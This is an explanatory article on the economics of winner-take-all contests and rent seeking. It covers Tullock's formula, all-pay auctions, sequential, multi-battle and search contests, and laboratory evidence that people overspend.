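# Winner-take-all contests, rent dissipation and agreements to split the prize beforehand

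## Contests in which one side takes everything

In a winner-take-all contest, several rivals spend money, time or other resources on a prize that only one of them receives. Suppose a government will issue a single import licence, worth 100 to whichever firm holds it, and two firms want it. Each spends 25 on lobbyists, lawyers and trips to the capital, and officials then choose between them. The winner gains 75 and the loser is out 25, so together they gain 50 from a licence worth 100. The other 50 is lost, in the sense that the people who did the lobbying could have spent that time producing something else.

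In economics, a rent is income that comes from a privilege and that open competition would not provide. Rent dissipation is the total effort of all rivals as a fraction of the prize's value, which is 50 percent in this example. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* contrasts contests, in which people fight over who will own things, with markets, in which they exchange things they already own.

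### Sunk effort, expected value and equilibrium

Effort in these models means anything that a rival gives up in order to win. It is sunk, so the loser does not get it back, whereas losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep their money. In a classroom anecdote from the Cato Institute's *Rent Seeking 101*, a teacher describes offering $100 to the student who bids the most. Every student must put the bid in an envelope, and the teacher keeps all the envelopes. A student who bids $30 against a rival's $31 loses both the prize and the $30. The teacher sometimes clears $50 or more after paying out the prize, which means the class has put in at least $150 to win $100.

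The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible gains, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of a licence worth 100 has an expected value of 50, so a firm that pays 25 for that chance gains 25 on average. A risk-neutral contestant cares only about this average and values a certain 50 and an even chance of 100 equally. Many contest models assume risk neutrality because it simplifies the arithmetic. Risk-averse contestants prefer the certain 50, so they value the same contest less.

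The figure of 25 in the example comes from a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no rival can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Against a rival that spends 25, a firm that cuts its own spending from 25 to 20 lowers its expected gain from 25 to 24.4, and a firm that raises it to 30 lowers its expected gain to 24.5. If both firms spent only 10, each could expect a gain of 40. But either firm could then raise its spending to 20, win two times in three, and expect a gain of 46.7, so neither will keep its spending at 10 unless something makes it do so.

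### Where the idea came from

The theory grew out of a puzzle about monopolies and tariffs, which economists had denounced for generations but whose measured social cost was small. A monopolist charges more than the competitive price, so some customers stop buying. Economists counted the value of those lost purchases as the social cost of monopoly. They treated the extra money that the remaining customers paid as a transfer, since the monopolist gained exactly what the customers lost. In 1954 Arnold Harberger measured the lost purchases for the United States at only 0.1 percent of gross national product, according to Charles Rowley's introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005). Studies of tariffs produced similarly small numbers.

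Gordon Tullock took up the puzzle in 1967 in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (reprinted by Springer as Tullock, 2008). He began with Robert Mundell's 1962 warning that unless somebody re-examined the tools behind such studies, people would conclude that economics no longer mattered. Harvey Leibenstein had proposed one answer in 1966, that firms sheltered from competition grow slack and let their costs rise. Tullock doubted it, because the owner of a sheltered firm still gets to spend every extra dollar of profit.

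Tullock argued that firms spend money to gain protection from competition. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) gives the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its competitors disappeared, and that can make them disappear by investing $99. The firm will make the investment. Its accounts will then show a profit of $1, so a statistician who looks for monopoly in the profit figures will find almost nothing, although the economy has used up $99 worth of resources. The older theory classed the monopoly profit as a transfer, but in this example $99 of it becomes a cost to the economy. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, credits Tullock with the first quantitative principle about the social cost of lobbying and favour seeking.

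Theft provided the clearest analogy. When a thief takes a wallet, the thief gains what the victim loses, and total income stays the same. But thieves compete for other people's money, and Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, point out that the waste comes before the theft, in the time and resources that all the would-be thieves put into planning. Potential victims add to the waste by buying locks. The *American Economic Review* rejected Tullock's article as wrong, and its referee advised him to remove the section on theft. George Stigler rejected it for the *Journal of Political Economy* on the ground that everybody already knew its argument. The *Southern Economic Journal* also rejected it as wrong. The *Western Economic Journal*, which was new and obscure, accepted the article at once and added the word "Theft" to its title.

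Few people read it there, and Anne Krueger had probably not seen it when she gave the idea its name. According to the Conversable Economist's *A Conversation with Anne Krueger* (2024), Krueger, then at the University of Minnesota, spent summers in the late 1960s and early 1970s travelling in countries such as Turkey, South Korea and India, often on American aid projects, and talked to business people there. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), she described how firms in such countries competed for import licences, and called this rent seeking.

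Krueger described many forms that the effort to win licences can take. Where officials handed out licences in proportion to a firm's productive capacity, a firm with idle machines could still profit from building more plant, because the new plant entitled it to more licences. This was true even if the total number of licences was fixed, so that the new plant added nothing to output. Where officials decided case by case, firms travelled to the capital, moved their offices there, paid bribes, or hired officials' relatives. Krueger argued that even bribes, which look like pure transfers, draw in resources, because if bribes make government posts lucrative, more people will pay for the schooling that the posts require, and some will sit unemployed while they wait for an opening.

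Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds in India came to 7.3 percent of national income in 1964, with about 70 percent of them from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she put the rents from import licences alone at about 15 percent of gross national product. She called the estimates rough. They measure the size of the prizes, and the economist Henderson notes that she did not try to work out what share of the rents people used up in pursuing them.

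Richard Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, filled in that missing step with an assumption. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner 1974), the working paper behind a 1975 article, treats the pursuit of a monopoly as a competitive business. Firms keep entering and spending until the expected profit from the pursuit falls to zero, when their combined spending equals the value of the prize. On this reasoning, all of the monopolist's extra revenue counts as social cost, and Harberger's estimate rises from 0.1 percent of national product to about 3.4 percent. Posner did not trust the new number either, because Harberger had inferred monopoly prices from high rates of return. A firm that has paid full price for its monopoly will show only an ordinary return, as in Tullock's example of the $1 profit.

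Hillman and Long observe that all three of these early writers, including Tullock in 1967, assumed complete dissipation, meaning that rivals would spend a total of 100 competing for a prize of 100. None of them had worked out how much a rival would choose to spend when the others were choosing at the same time. Tullock's 1980 essay *Efficient Rent Seeking* gave a formula that made it possible to answer that question.

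### Tullock's formula

A contest success function is a formula that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. In Tullock's version, a rival's chance equals its own effort raised to the power r, divided by the sum of all the rivals' efforts, each raised to the same power. Let V be the value of the prize, n the number of rivals, and x the effort of a rival, with a subscript to identify which one. The chance p that rival i wins is then

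p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

and a risk-neutral rival with this chance can expect to gain

p_i × V − x_i

Effort x_i is subtracted whether or not rival i wins, because it is sunk. If nobody spends anything, each rival has a 1/n chance of winning.

With r = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which rivals buy as many tickets as they like and one ticket wins. A firm that buys half the tickets has a one-in-two chance of winning. The example of the two firms that each spend 25 uses this rule.

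The exponent r measures decisiveness, or how likely the larger effort is to win. The odds between any two rivals equal the ratio of their efforts, raised to the power r. If one firm spends 30 and another spends 20, the ratio is 1.5, and their chances of winning are as follows.

| Decisiveness (r) | Chance of the firm that spends 30 | Chance of the firm that spends 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
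| 0.5 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |
| Infinite | 100% | 0% |

At r = 0, effort makes no difference and the winner is chosen by pure chance. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) loosely describes values of r below 1 as decreasing returns to aggressive bidding, and values above 1 as increasing returns. When r is infinite, the highest effort wins for certain and everyone pays. Economists call this limiting contest an all-pay auction, and the teacher with the envelopes was running one. Most real contests fall short of this limit. Baye and colleagues remark that an official awarding a licence may consider things other than the money spent, or may judge only imperfectly who has bid more.

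Tullock's formula is used partly because it is convenient, but there is also an argument for it from principle. Corchón reports a 1996 proof by Stergios Skaperdas that it is the only formula that meets a handful of conditions. Every rival who makes an effort has some chance of winning. More effort raises a rival's own chance and lowers everybody else's. The chances depend on how much effort each rival makes, not on who the rivals are or whether effort is counted in dollars or cents. If a rival drops out, the relative chances of the others stay the same.

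Tullock's formula assumes that a third rival does not change the relative chances of the other two, and Corchón questions this with the example of a small sports league. Team 1 always does better than team 2 in their matches, but the matches between team 1 and team 3 can go either way. Given the points that team 2 takes from team 3, those matches decide whether team 1 or team 2 wins the title, and each has a 50 percent chance. If team 3 leaves the league, team 1 wins every time. The objection does not apply to contests between two rivals, but with three or more it is a reason to treat the formula as an approximation.

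Corchón also mentions that p in the same formula can stand for the fraction of the prize a rival receives, instead of its chance of receiving all of it. Such a contest is called a share contest. Krueger's licences, allocated in proportion to capacity, were an example, since every firm got some. A risk-neutral firm values a 40 percent chance of 100 the same as a certain 40, so it will spend the same amount in either case. Dividing the prize according to effort therefore removes the risk without reducing the waste.

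### From import licences to wars

Economists have applied the model to much more than import licences. Corchón's examples include parties that buy advertising to win office, litigants who hire lawyers, states that raise armies to fight over land, and cities that bid to host the Olympic Games. More recent writers have added the race to build advanced AI. What counts as waste depends on the contest. A fight over a monopoly right creates nothing of value to society, and Corchón notes that a planner concerned with social welfare would stop it. The same planner might subsidise a research contest, because the effort produces an invention.

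Much of the effort in a patent race can go to waste. Tullock, in the 2005 collection, imagines an invention that would earn its patent holder $1 million but still requires solving ten problems at $100,000 each. Company A spends $1 million, solves all ten and takes the patent, while companies B and C each spend $800,000, solve eight and get nothing. Together they have spent $2.6 million on a prize worth $1 million, and A also learned most of what B and C did. Tullock would not call this rent seeking, a term he reserved for lobbying government for privileges that make society poorer, but he acknowledged the resemblance.

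He then assumes that the companies foresee the danger. Each expects that two others will probably start on the same problem with equally good scientists, leaving it about a one-in-three chance of winning. So each waits until other people have solved more of the ten problems and the remaining work is cheap, and then all three start at once and race for the patent anyway. Their foresight shortens the race and delays the invention, but does not end the duplication.

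The companies in this story never talk to each other. Tullock's other examples suggest what they might gain if they did, or if somebody imposed restraint on them. Businesses along American interstate highways used to put up large, conspicuous billboards, which each needed only because the others had them. Legislation then replaced the billboards with small plaques on a shared information board. Drivers get the same information, advertisers pay much less, and as far as Tullock knew, the businesses were satisfied with the change.

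A deal would be just as favourable for the two firms seeking the licence. Before hiring any lobbyists, they could agree that one of them will apply and pay the other 50. Each would then have 50 for certain, instead of the expected 25 from the contest. A deal like this, made before anyone spends effort and meant to replace the contest, is a pre-contest agreement. If firms, litigants, laboratories and governments can all foresee the waste, why do they not divide the prize first?

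## How much of the prize the rivals burn

Rivals who agree beforehand to divide a prize save the effort they would otherwise have spent competing for it. In models of contests, that effort ranges from nothing to the whole value of the prize, depending on the number of rivals and how reliably greater effort wins. The two firms that each spent 25 on a licence worth 100 are one case of a general result that follows from Tullock's formula.

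### Equal rivals

Suppose that n rivals all value the prize at V. Each should go on adding effort for as long as one more unit improves its prospects by more than one unit. Under Tullock's formula, a small extra unit of effort raises a rival's chance of winning by

r × p × (1 − p) / x

where x is the rival's present effort and p is its present chance. (This is the derivative of the formula with respect to the rival's own effort.) Extra effort buys more in a decisive contest, where r is high, and less for a rival that already spends heavily.

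In equilibrium the extra unit is worth exactly what it costs, so V × r × p × (1 − p) / x equals 1. Equal rivals spend equal amounts and each win with probability 1/n, which makes p × (1 − p) equal to (n − 1)/n². Rearranging gives

effort of each rival = r × V × (n − 1) / n²

total effort = r × V × (n − 1) / n

expected gain of each rival = V × (n − r(n − 1)) / n²

Corchón gives the same results. The table applies the formulas to a prize of 100.

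| Rivals (n) | Decisiveness (r) | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

As rivals join, each spends less but together they spend more, and the total approaches r × V. With r = 1, a contest therefore comes close to the complete dissipation that Posner assumed only when it has a great many rivals. The percentage burned does not depend on the value of the prize. Two firms competing for a licence worth 1 million will burn half its value, the same share as for a licence worth 100.

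The number of rivals need not be fixed. Corchón lets people choose between entering the contest and doing productive work that earns a set amount. People enter until the expected gain from the contest falls to what the work pays. If r = 1 and the work pays 4, five people compete for the prize of 100 and spend 80 in total. If the work pays only 1, ten people compete and spend 90. Anything that lowers the return on productive work draws more people into the contest. Corchón points out that a larger supply of a natural resource can have this effect, and that the extra rent seeking can then outweigh the resource's benefit.

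### Where the simple solution fails

With two rivals and r = 2, each spends 50 for an even chance of 100 and gains nothing on average. If r rises to 3, the formula gives 75 each, or 150 in total. Tullock took such results to mean that rivals could rationally spend more than the prize is worth, which economists call overdissipation.

But 75 each is not an equilibrium. A firm that pays 75 for an even chance of 100 expects to lose 25, and it would lose nothing by staying out. If it stays out, the other firm has no reason to spend 75 and will cut its spending to a token amount. The first firm can then re-enter with a slightly larger amount and probably win, and the bidding climbs again, so no pair of fixed amounts is stable.

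The formula holds only while it gives each rival an expected gain of at least zero, which requires the decisiveness r to be at most n/(n − 1). This limit falls as rivals are added, from 2 for two rivals to 1.5 for three, 1.25 for five and about 1.11 for ten. With five rivals and r = 1.5, the formula has each rival spend 24, or 120 in total for a prize of 100, so at least one of them would do better to stay out.

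If somebody always wins the prize and all rivals value it equally, their total effort cannot exceed the prize on average, whatever the value of r. Their expected gains add up to the value of the prize minus their expected total effort. No rival will accept an expected loss, because it can always spend nothing, so this sum cannot be negative.

With three or more rivals and r between n/(n − 1) and 2, some can stay out while the others spend fixed amounts. When five rivals compete and r = 1.5, for example, it is an equilibrium for three of them to spend 33.3 each and the other two to spend nothing. Once r is greater than 2, no fixed amounts are stable even for two rivals, so they have to use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random among several amounts, each with a set probability. In their 1994 paper on Tullock's game with r above 2, Baye and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium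 in which all rivals use the same mixed strategy. When rivals can choose any amount, together they spend on average exactly the value of the prize. When they can choose only certain amounts, such as whole dollars, they may spend somewhat less, and the paper calculates how much less.

Two rivals therefore burn the whole prize on average at r = 2, and making the contest more decisive does not change the average. This matters to organisers who want effort, such as the sponsor of a research prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) studies organisers who each run a winner-take-all contest and compete for contestants. Choosing any r of 2 or more is an equilibrium for these organisers, even though contestants gain nothing on average from such a contest.

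### The all-pay auction

*Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) explains why fixed bids cannot be an equilibrium in an all-pay auction, the limiting contest in which r is infinite. Anyone who bids a positive amount below the highest bid is sure to lose that money and would do better to bid nothing, so all the positive bids must be equal. If two or more rivals make that bid, any of them can win outright by bidding a penny more. If only one does, that rival can bid slightly less and still win. If nobody bids, any rival can win by bidding a penny.

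With two rivals and a prize of 100, the solution is for each to draw its bid at random from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. If one firm does this and the other bids 30, the other wins 30 percent of the time, so it pays 30 for an expected prize of 30. If it bids 80, it pays 80 for an expected prize of 80. Its expected gain is zero whatever it bids in this range, so it has no reason to prefer one bid to another and may as well draw at random too. Each firm bids 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100.

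Hillman and Samet extend this to any number of rivals. The probability that a rival bids no more than x is then

(x / V)^(1/(n − 1))

and its average bid is V/n, so that total spending is again V on average. Additional rivals make small bids more common. A rival bids 25 or less a quarter of the time when there are two rivals, and half the time when there are three. With ten rivals, about 60 percent of bids are below 1, and a few large ones make up most of the spending.

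Total spending varies widely around the average. If the two firms draw 20 and 30, they spend 50 in total and the winner makes a profit of 70. If they draw 70 and 80, they spend 150, the winner makes a profit of 20 and the loser loses 70. Total spending exceeds the prize of 100 half the time, and exceeds 150 one time in eight. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculate that the probability of overspending falls from 0.50 with two rivals to 0.44 as their number grows without limit. So Tullock was wrong about what rivals would plan to spend, but such contests would still often cost more than the prize.

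Posner and others counted the whole of a monopolist's rent as a social cost. The economist Franklin Fisher objected that this requires perfect competition for the rent. As Hillman and Samet note, connections, inside knowledge or an incumbent's position may leave only a few firms with any hope of winning a licence. They answer that two firms are enough, because even if other potential rivals stay out, those that remain spend the full value of the prize on average. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1990) found that the all-pay auction has many equilibria when there are more than two equal rivals, but that total spending and payoffs are the same on average in all of them. Full dissipation with so few firms depends on the contest being decisive enough. With two firms and r = 1, they spend only half of the rent.

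Hillman and Samet allow for two exceptions. Risk-averse rivals bid less. So do rivals that face a minimum bid, because some of them then bid nothing. Suppose that two firms compete for a licence worth 100 and the smallest permitted bid is 20. In equilibrium each firm stays out one time in five, so one time in 25 neither bids and nobody gets the licence. The expected value of the prize is then 96, and together the firms spend that much on average. With more rivals, the shortfall from 100 grows towards 20, the size of the minimum bid.

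### Unequal rivals

Few real rivals are equal, and inequality usually reduces the waste. Suppose one firm values the licence at 100 and the other at 50. In equilibrium with r = 1, each firm's chance of winning, p, is proportional to its valuation, and its effort is its valuation multiplied by p × (1 − p). The first firm spends 22.2 and wins two times in three, and the second spends 11.1. Their total of 33.3 is less than the 37.5 that two firms would spend if both valued the licence at 75.

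The reduction is much larger in an all-pay auction. The second firm will never bid more than 50, so the first has no reason to do so. In equilibrium the first firm picks its bid at random, with every amount from 0 to 50 equally likely. The second stays out half the time and otherwise bids in the same way. On average they bid 25 and 12.5, a total of 37.5, compared with 75 for two equal firms with the same average valuation. The first firm wins three times in four and expects to gain 50, while the second expects to gain nothing.

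| Valuations of the two rivals | Total effort, Tullock contest with r = 1 | Average total effort, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 75 and 75 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 100 and 50 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| 50 and 50 | 25 | 50 |

A rival that values the prize much less than the others may not compete at all. If two firms value a licence at 100 and r = 1, they spend 50 between them. A third firm that spends 1 against their 50 has a slightly less than one in fifty chance of winning, which is not worth 1 to a firm that values the licence at 50 or less. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, use differences in valuation to explain why few parties actively compete for influence over any one political decision, and why they spend little compared with what the decision is worth.

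An unequal contest also causes a loss when the firm that values the licence less wins it. In the example with r = 1, this happens one time in three, compared with half the time in a coin toss. A firm that values the licence much more than its rival may therefore prefer the contest to a free coin toss. Corchón calculates that with two rivals and r = 1, this happens when one valuation is more than about 2.4 times the other. For example, a firm that values the licence at 100 and faces a rival that values it at 40 expects to gain 51 from the contest and 50 from a coin toss, so it would want better than even odds before it gave up the contest.

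The rivals may also value the prize equally but face different odds, for example because the officials who award the licence favour one firm. Corchón shows that if equal spending would give one firm a 90 percent chance of winning, both firms still spend the same amount. With r = 1 and a prize of 100, each spends 9, so the favoured firm expects to gain 81 and the other expects to gain 1. Together they burn 18 percent of the prize, compared with 50 percent when the officials are neutral.

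Rival groups spend less for a different reason. Suppose two industries lobby over a regulation, and each has ten firms that would gain 100 apiece if their side won. Each firm decides how much to contribute. Corchón shows that when effort has a constant cost, a group's total effort does not depend on its size. With r = 1, each industry spends 25, as a single firm would, because each firm considers only its own gain and relies on the others to contribute. Together, the two industries spend 50 on a regulation worth 1,000 to the winning side.

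### Contests in which the difference counts

Under Tullock's formula, a rival that spends nothing is certain to lose to one that spends even a penny, so both rivals must spend something in equilibrium. If neither spent anything, either could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent by spending a penny. If only one spent, it would do better to cut its spending to almost nothing, and the other would then have reason to spend too.

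Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considered this a crucial flaw, because peace and submission do occur. He proposed a formula in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two efforts. In a contest between two rivals, the first wins with probability

p_1 = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x_2 − x_1)))

where e is about 2.718 and k is a number that measures how much a given difference counts. Take k = 0.04. A rival that spends 10 against 0 wins about 60 percent of the time, and so does a rival that spends 110 against 100. Under Tullock's formula with r = 1, the corresponding chances are 100 and 52 percent.

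With this formula, peace can be an equilibrium. If neither side is making any effort, the first unit a rival spends raises its chance of winning by k/4. When k = 0.04 and the prize is worth 100, that is one percentage point, worth exactly the 1 unit spent. Each further unit adds less, so neither side gains by starting a fight, and each keeps its even chance, worth 50, without spending anything. If the prize were worth 400 to both sides, the first unit would be worth 4, and peace would no longer be an equilibrium. Peace lasts only while the prize is worth no more than 4/k, so the formula predicts it where the stakes are low or where a small advantage in effort counts for little.

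When the stakes are unequal, one side may submit by spending nothing. In Hirshleifer's example, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, again with k = 0.04. The first spends about 66. The second spends nothing, because resisting would cost more than it gained, but still has a 6.7 percent chance of winning the prize, or a 6.7 percent share of it. Hirshleifer compares this with a country that surrenders because it expects to keep something, since a conqueror finds it costly to locate and extract all the spoils.

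Which formula fits depends on the kind of contest. Hirshleifer expects the ratio of efforts to matter where the battlefield is uniform, information is complete and weapons never lose their effectiveness, and the difference to matter where the losing side can retreat to a refuge or the winner grows tired or distracted. The difference formula also fits the observation that extra troops matter most when two armies are nearly equal. Corchón objects that the chances it gives depend on the unit in which effort is counted. Rescaling k fixes this, but it also means that k cannot be carried over between contests of different sizes.

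Predicted waste depends heavily on the formula. For two equal rivals and a prize of 100, the difference formula with k = 0.04 predicts no spending, Tullock's formula with r = 1 predicts total spending of 50, and the all-pay auction predicts 100.

### Rivals that move in turn

All of these results assume that rivals choose their efforts without seeing what the others have spent. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, works out what happens under Tullock's formula with r = 1 when rivals move one after another and each sees the total spent so far. Two equal rivals still spend 25 each on a prize of 100, but with three or more, the total is higher than when they move at the same time.

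| Rivals | Total effort, all at once | Total effort, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 78.9 |
| 4 | 75 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 80 | 95.9 |

Five rivals moving in turn spend as much in total as 24 moving at once. Fourteen moving in turn spend more than 16,000 rivals do when they all move at once.

A rival whose effort others can see has an extra motive to spend, because a large effort discourages those who come later. Later rivals cut back, but by less than the earlier ones have added. With three rivals and a prize of 100, the first spends 35.9, the second 26.3 and the third 16.7. The first expects to gain 9.6 and the third only 4.5, but even the first would be better off if nobody could see anyone else's effort, since each rival would then expect to gain 11.1.

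Partial disclosure has an intermediate effect. The total is 75 if one rival moves first and the other two then move together, or if two move together and the third follows. Hinnosaar concludes that a government that wants to limit lobbying should keep spending hidden during the contest, and that a sponsor who wants research should publish every team's progress. This runs against the usual case for transparency in lobbying, though the model leaves out other purposes of disclosure, such as exposing corruption. The model also assumes that each rival chooses its effort only once. If a firm can add to its spending after seeing what its rivals do, an early effort deters less.

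### Contests with many battles

Wars, patent suits and primary elections consist of many battles, and the rivals can adjust their effort after each one. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that rivals in such a contest never burn the whole prize on average, provided the contest can end after some finite number of battles. The theorem covers battles with an element of chance, including Tullock's formula with r up to 1, but not a series of all-pay auctions.

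A best-of-three series shows how the savings arise. Suppose that two firms compete for a prize of 100 and that r = 1 in every battle. If each has won once, the last battle is the simple contest in which each spends 25 and expects to gain 25. Now suppose that one firm has won the first battle. If it also wins the second, it gets the prize, and if it loses, it still has a position worth 25, so the second battle is worth 75 to it. The second battle is worth only 25 to the other firm, because winning it leads to the last battle and not to the prize. In the second battle, the leader spends about 14 and the other firm about 5, and the leader wins three times in four.

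Each firm spends about 16 on the first battle, or about 33 between them. Together they spend 19 on the second battle and 50 on the third, which takes place only one time in four. The series therefore costs 64 on average, compared with 50 for a single battle. An early win, perhaps a lucky one, makes the contest lopsided and lowers both sides' effort in the second battle, which economists call the discouragement effect.

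The theorem gives a ceiling on spending, which is the fraction

1 − φ^L

of the prize. L is the smallest number of battles in which the contest can end, and φ is the fraction of a single battle's value that each of two equal rivals expects to keep. With r = 1, φ is a quarter, so the ceiling is 75 percent for one battle and about 94 percent for a best-of-three series. The ceiling approaches 100 percent as contests get longer, but actual spending may not. In a tug-of-war, where one side must get a set number of wins ahead, Deng, Fu and colleagues show that spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize however large the required lead. The side that falls far behind gives up long before the end.

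In tugs-of-war and best-of series, only the number of wins counts, not their order, so an early win keeps its value to the end. If a rival must instead win a set number of battles in a row, a single defeat wipes out its lead, so the side that is behind always has a reason to fight. Total spending approaches the full prize as the required run gets longer. The same happens in any contest where the lead is nearly certain to change hands before the end, and only in such contests. One example is a tug-of-war in which chance events sometimes reset the score to zero, as a new technology might erase an established firm's lead.

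### Contests to find the best entry

In many contests, rivals pay for attempts whose quality they cannot control, as when firms build prototypes and the sponsor rewards the best one. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, model rivals who pay a fixed cost for each attempt, see how good it is, then submit it or try again. The best submission wins the whole prize. They describe AI laboratories tuning model designs and drug companies screening compounds as similar cases, except that the reward in those cases also depends on the quality of the result.

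If the number of attempts is unlimited, every rival uses the same cutoff and submits the first attempt that exceeds it. The probability that an attempt does so is

n × c / V

where c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose that two firms compete for 100 and that an attempt costs 5. Each submits only an attempt in the top 10 percent, needs ten attempts on average to get one, and so spends 50. With five firms, each accepts anything in the top quarter, needs four attempts on average, and spends 20. The total is 100 in both cases, and no firm gains anything on average.

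A firm that submits an attempt that only just reaches the cutoff is sure to lose, because every other firm submits something better. Submitting it is therefore worth nothing. At the cutoff, the firm is indifferent between submitting and trying again, so trying again must also be worth nothing.

Rivals therefore together spend the full value of the prize on average. Each follows a fixed rule, whereas rivals in an all-pay auction must choose their spending at random. The randomness here comes from the quality of the attempts, so actual spending still varies. In the example with two firms, the total exceeds 100 about 39 percent of the time.

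A deadline that limits attempts leaves the firms with an expected gain, because they can't keep trying until it has disappeared. If each of the two firms can make only two attempts and may submit the better one, they spend about 18 between them, and each expects to gain about 41.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt also consider a sponsor who splits the money among several ranks. With unlimited attempts, the split doesn't change average total spending as long as the last-placed rival gets nothing. Three firms competing for prizes of 60, 40 and 0 spend a total of 100 on average, as they would for a single prize of 100. Paying the last-placed firm reduces spending, because every firm can then count on receiving at least that much. Two firms competing for prizes of 80 and 20 spend a total of 60 on average, leaving each with an average gain of 20.

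## What people and firms actually spend

The equilibrium formulas predict how much of a prize's value rivals will spend trying to win it. Volunteers in laboratory contests spend far more than predicted, while firms and lobbies that seek favours from governments appear to spend far less.

### A contest in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers can usually see who won a contest but not how hard each rival tried. In an experiment, they set the rules and record every choice. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, had 144 Purdue University undergraduates play 20 rounds of each of three contests. A computer paired the students at random and changed the pairs every round, so nobody could reach an understanding with a particular opponent.

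In each round, every student received 100 francs of play money, worth $2.50, and chose an effort between 0 and 100 to compete for a prize of another 100 francs. The cost rose faster than the effort, so an effort of 50 cost 25 francs and an effort of 100 cost 100. To imitate luck, the computer multiplied each student's effort by a random number and counted the result as the student's performance. The random number lay between 0.5 and 1.5 in half the sessions and between 0 and 2 in the other half.

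In one contest, the student who performed better won the prize. In another, a lottery decided who won the whole prize, and each student's chance equalled their share of the pair's total performance, as in Tullock's formula with r = 1. In the third, the two students split the prize in proportion to their performance. The table compares the students' choices with the equilibrium. Its last two columns give the combined cost of both students' effort as a percentage of the prize, calculated from their average earnings.

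| Contest | Luck | Equilibrium effort | Average effort | Predicted burn | Actual burn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performance wins | Small | 70.7 | 62.4 | 100% | 87% |
| Better performance wins | Large | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50% | 58% |
| Lottery | Small | 34.6 | 51.3 | 24% | 61% |
| Lottery | Large | 31.1 | 46.1 | 19% | 48% |
| Shared prize | Small | 34.6 | 45.2 | 24% | 46% |
| Shared prize | Large | 31.1 | 42.4 | 19% | 42% |

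In the lottery, students exerted about 48 percent more effort than in equilibrium, and because costs rose steeply with effort, they spent about two and a half times the predicted amount. In theory, risk-neutral players should exert the same effort for a share of the prize as for a chance to win all of it. The students exerted less effort for a share, though still more than predicted.

### How large the overspending is

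In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) surveyed 30 experiments that used Tullock's formula with r = 1. In 28 of them, participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, and the median excess was 72 percent. At that rate, two rivals for a prize of 100 would spend 43 each instead of 25, for a total of 86, and four rivals would spend a total of 129.

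The excess varied from 10 to 256 percent across the 28 experiments. The highest figure comes from a contest that people played only once, in groups of five, for a prize of $5. They spent $2.85 each on average, or more than $14 per group. Sheremeta found that overspending rises with the number of contestants and with the amount of money that experimenters give them beforehand. Chowdhury and Marini (2024) report in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* that, in further analysis of the same data, the effect of this money reverses once the sum is large enough.

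Participants also overspend in all-pay auctions. Breaban, Noussair and Popescu (2018, *Contests with money and time*) ran auctions in which people bid either money or their own time. On average, people were worse off for taking part in either kind.

The theory does better at predicting what raises or lowers effort. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018), a review, reports that most such predictions hold up. Total effort rises with the value of the prize and the number of rivals, and falls when rivals are unequal or luck matters more. Participants spend less as they gain experience, but their average spending stays above the equilibrium.

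### Why people overspend

One explanation is that participants make mistakes. Someone who did not understand the game might spend a random amount between zero and their full allowance, so a larger allowance would lead to more spending. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where equilibrium spending is 22.5 per person. Participants with an allowance of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and those with 40 spent 21.0. Purely random choices would have averaged 30 and 20. The results fit the idea that many choices are close to random, although people with more money may also be more willing to spend it.

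Mistakes about what the rival will do cannot produce overspending. With two rivals, r = 1 and a prize of 100, a player who expects the other to spend 25 should spend 25, one who expects 50 should spend only 20.7, and no expectation justifies spending more than 25. The errors must therefore concern the player's own choice, and little in the game helps players correct them. A player who spends 50 against a rival's 25 still gains 16.7 on average, compared with 25 for the best choice, and each round reveals only a win or a loss. Sheremeta reports that pairs of people who decided together spent 25 percent less than individuals, which also suggests that some of the excess is error.

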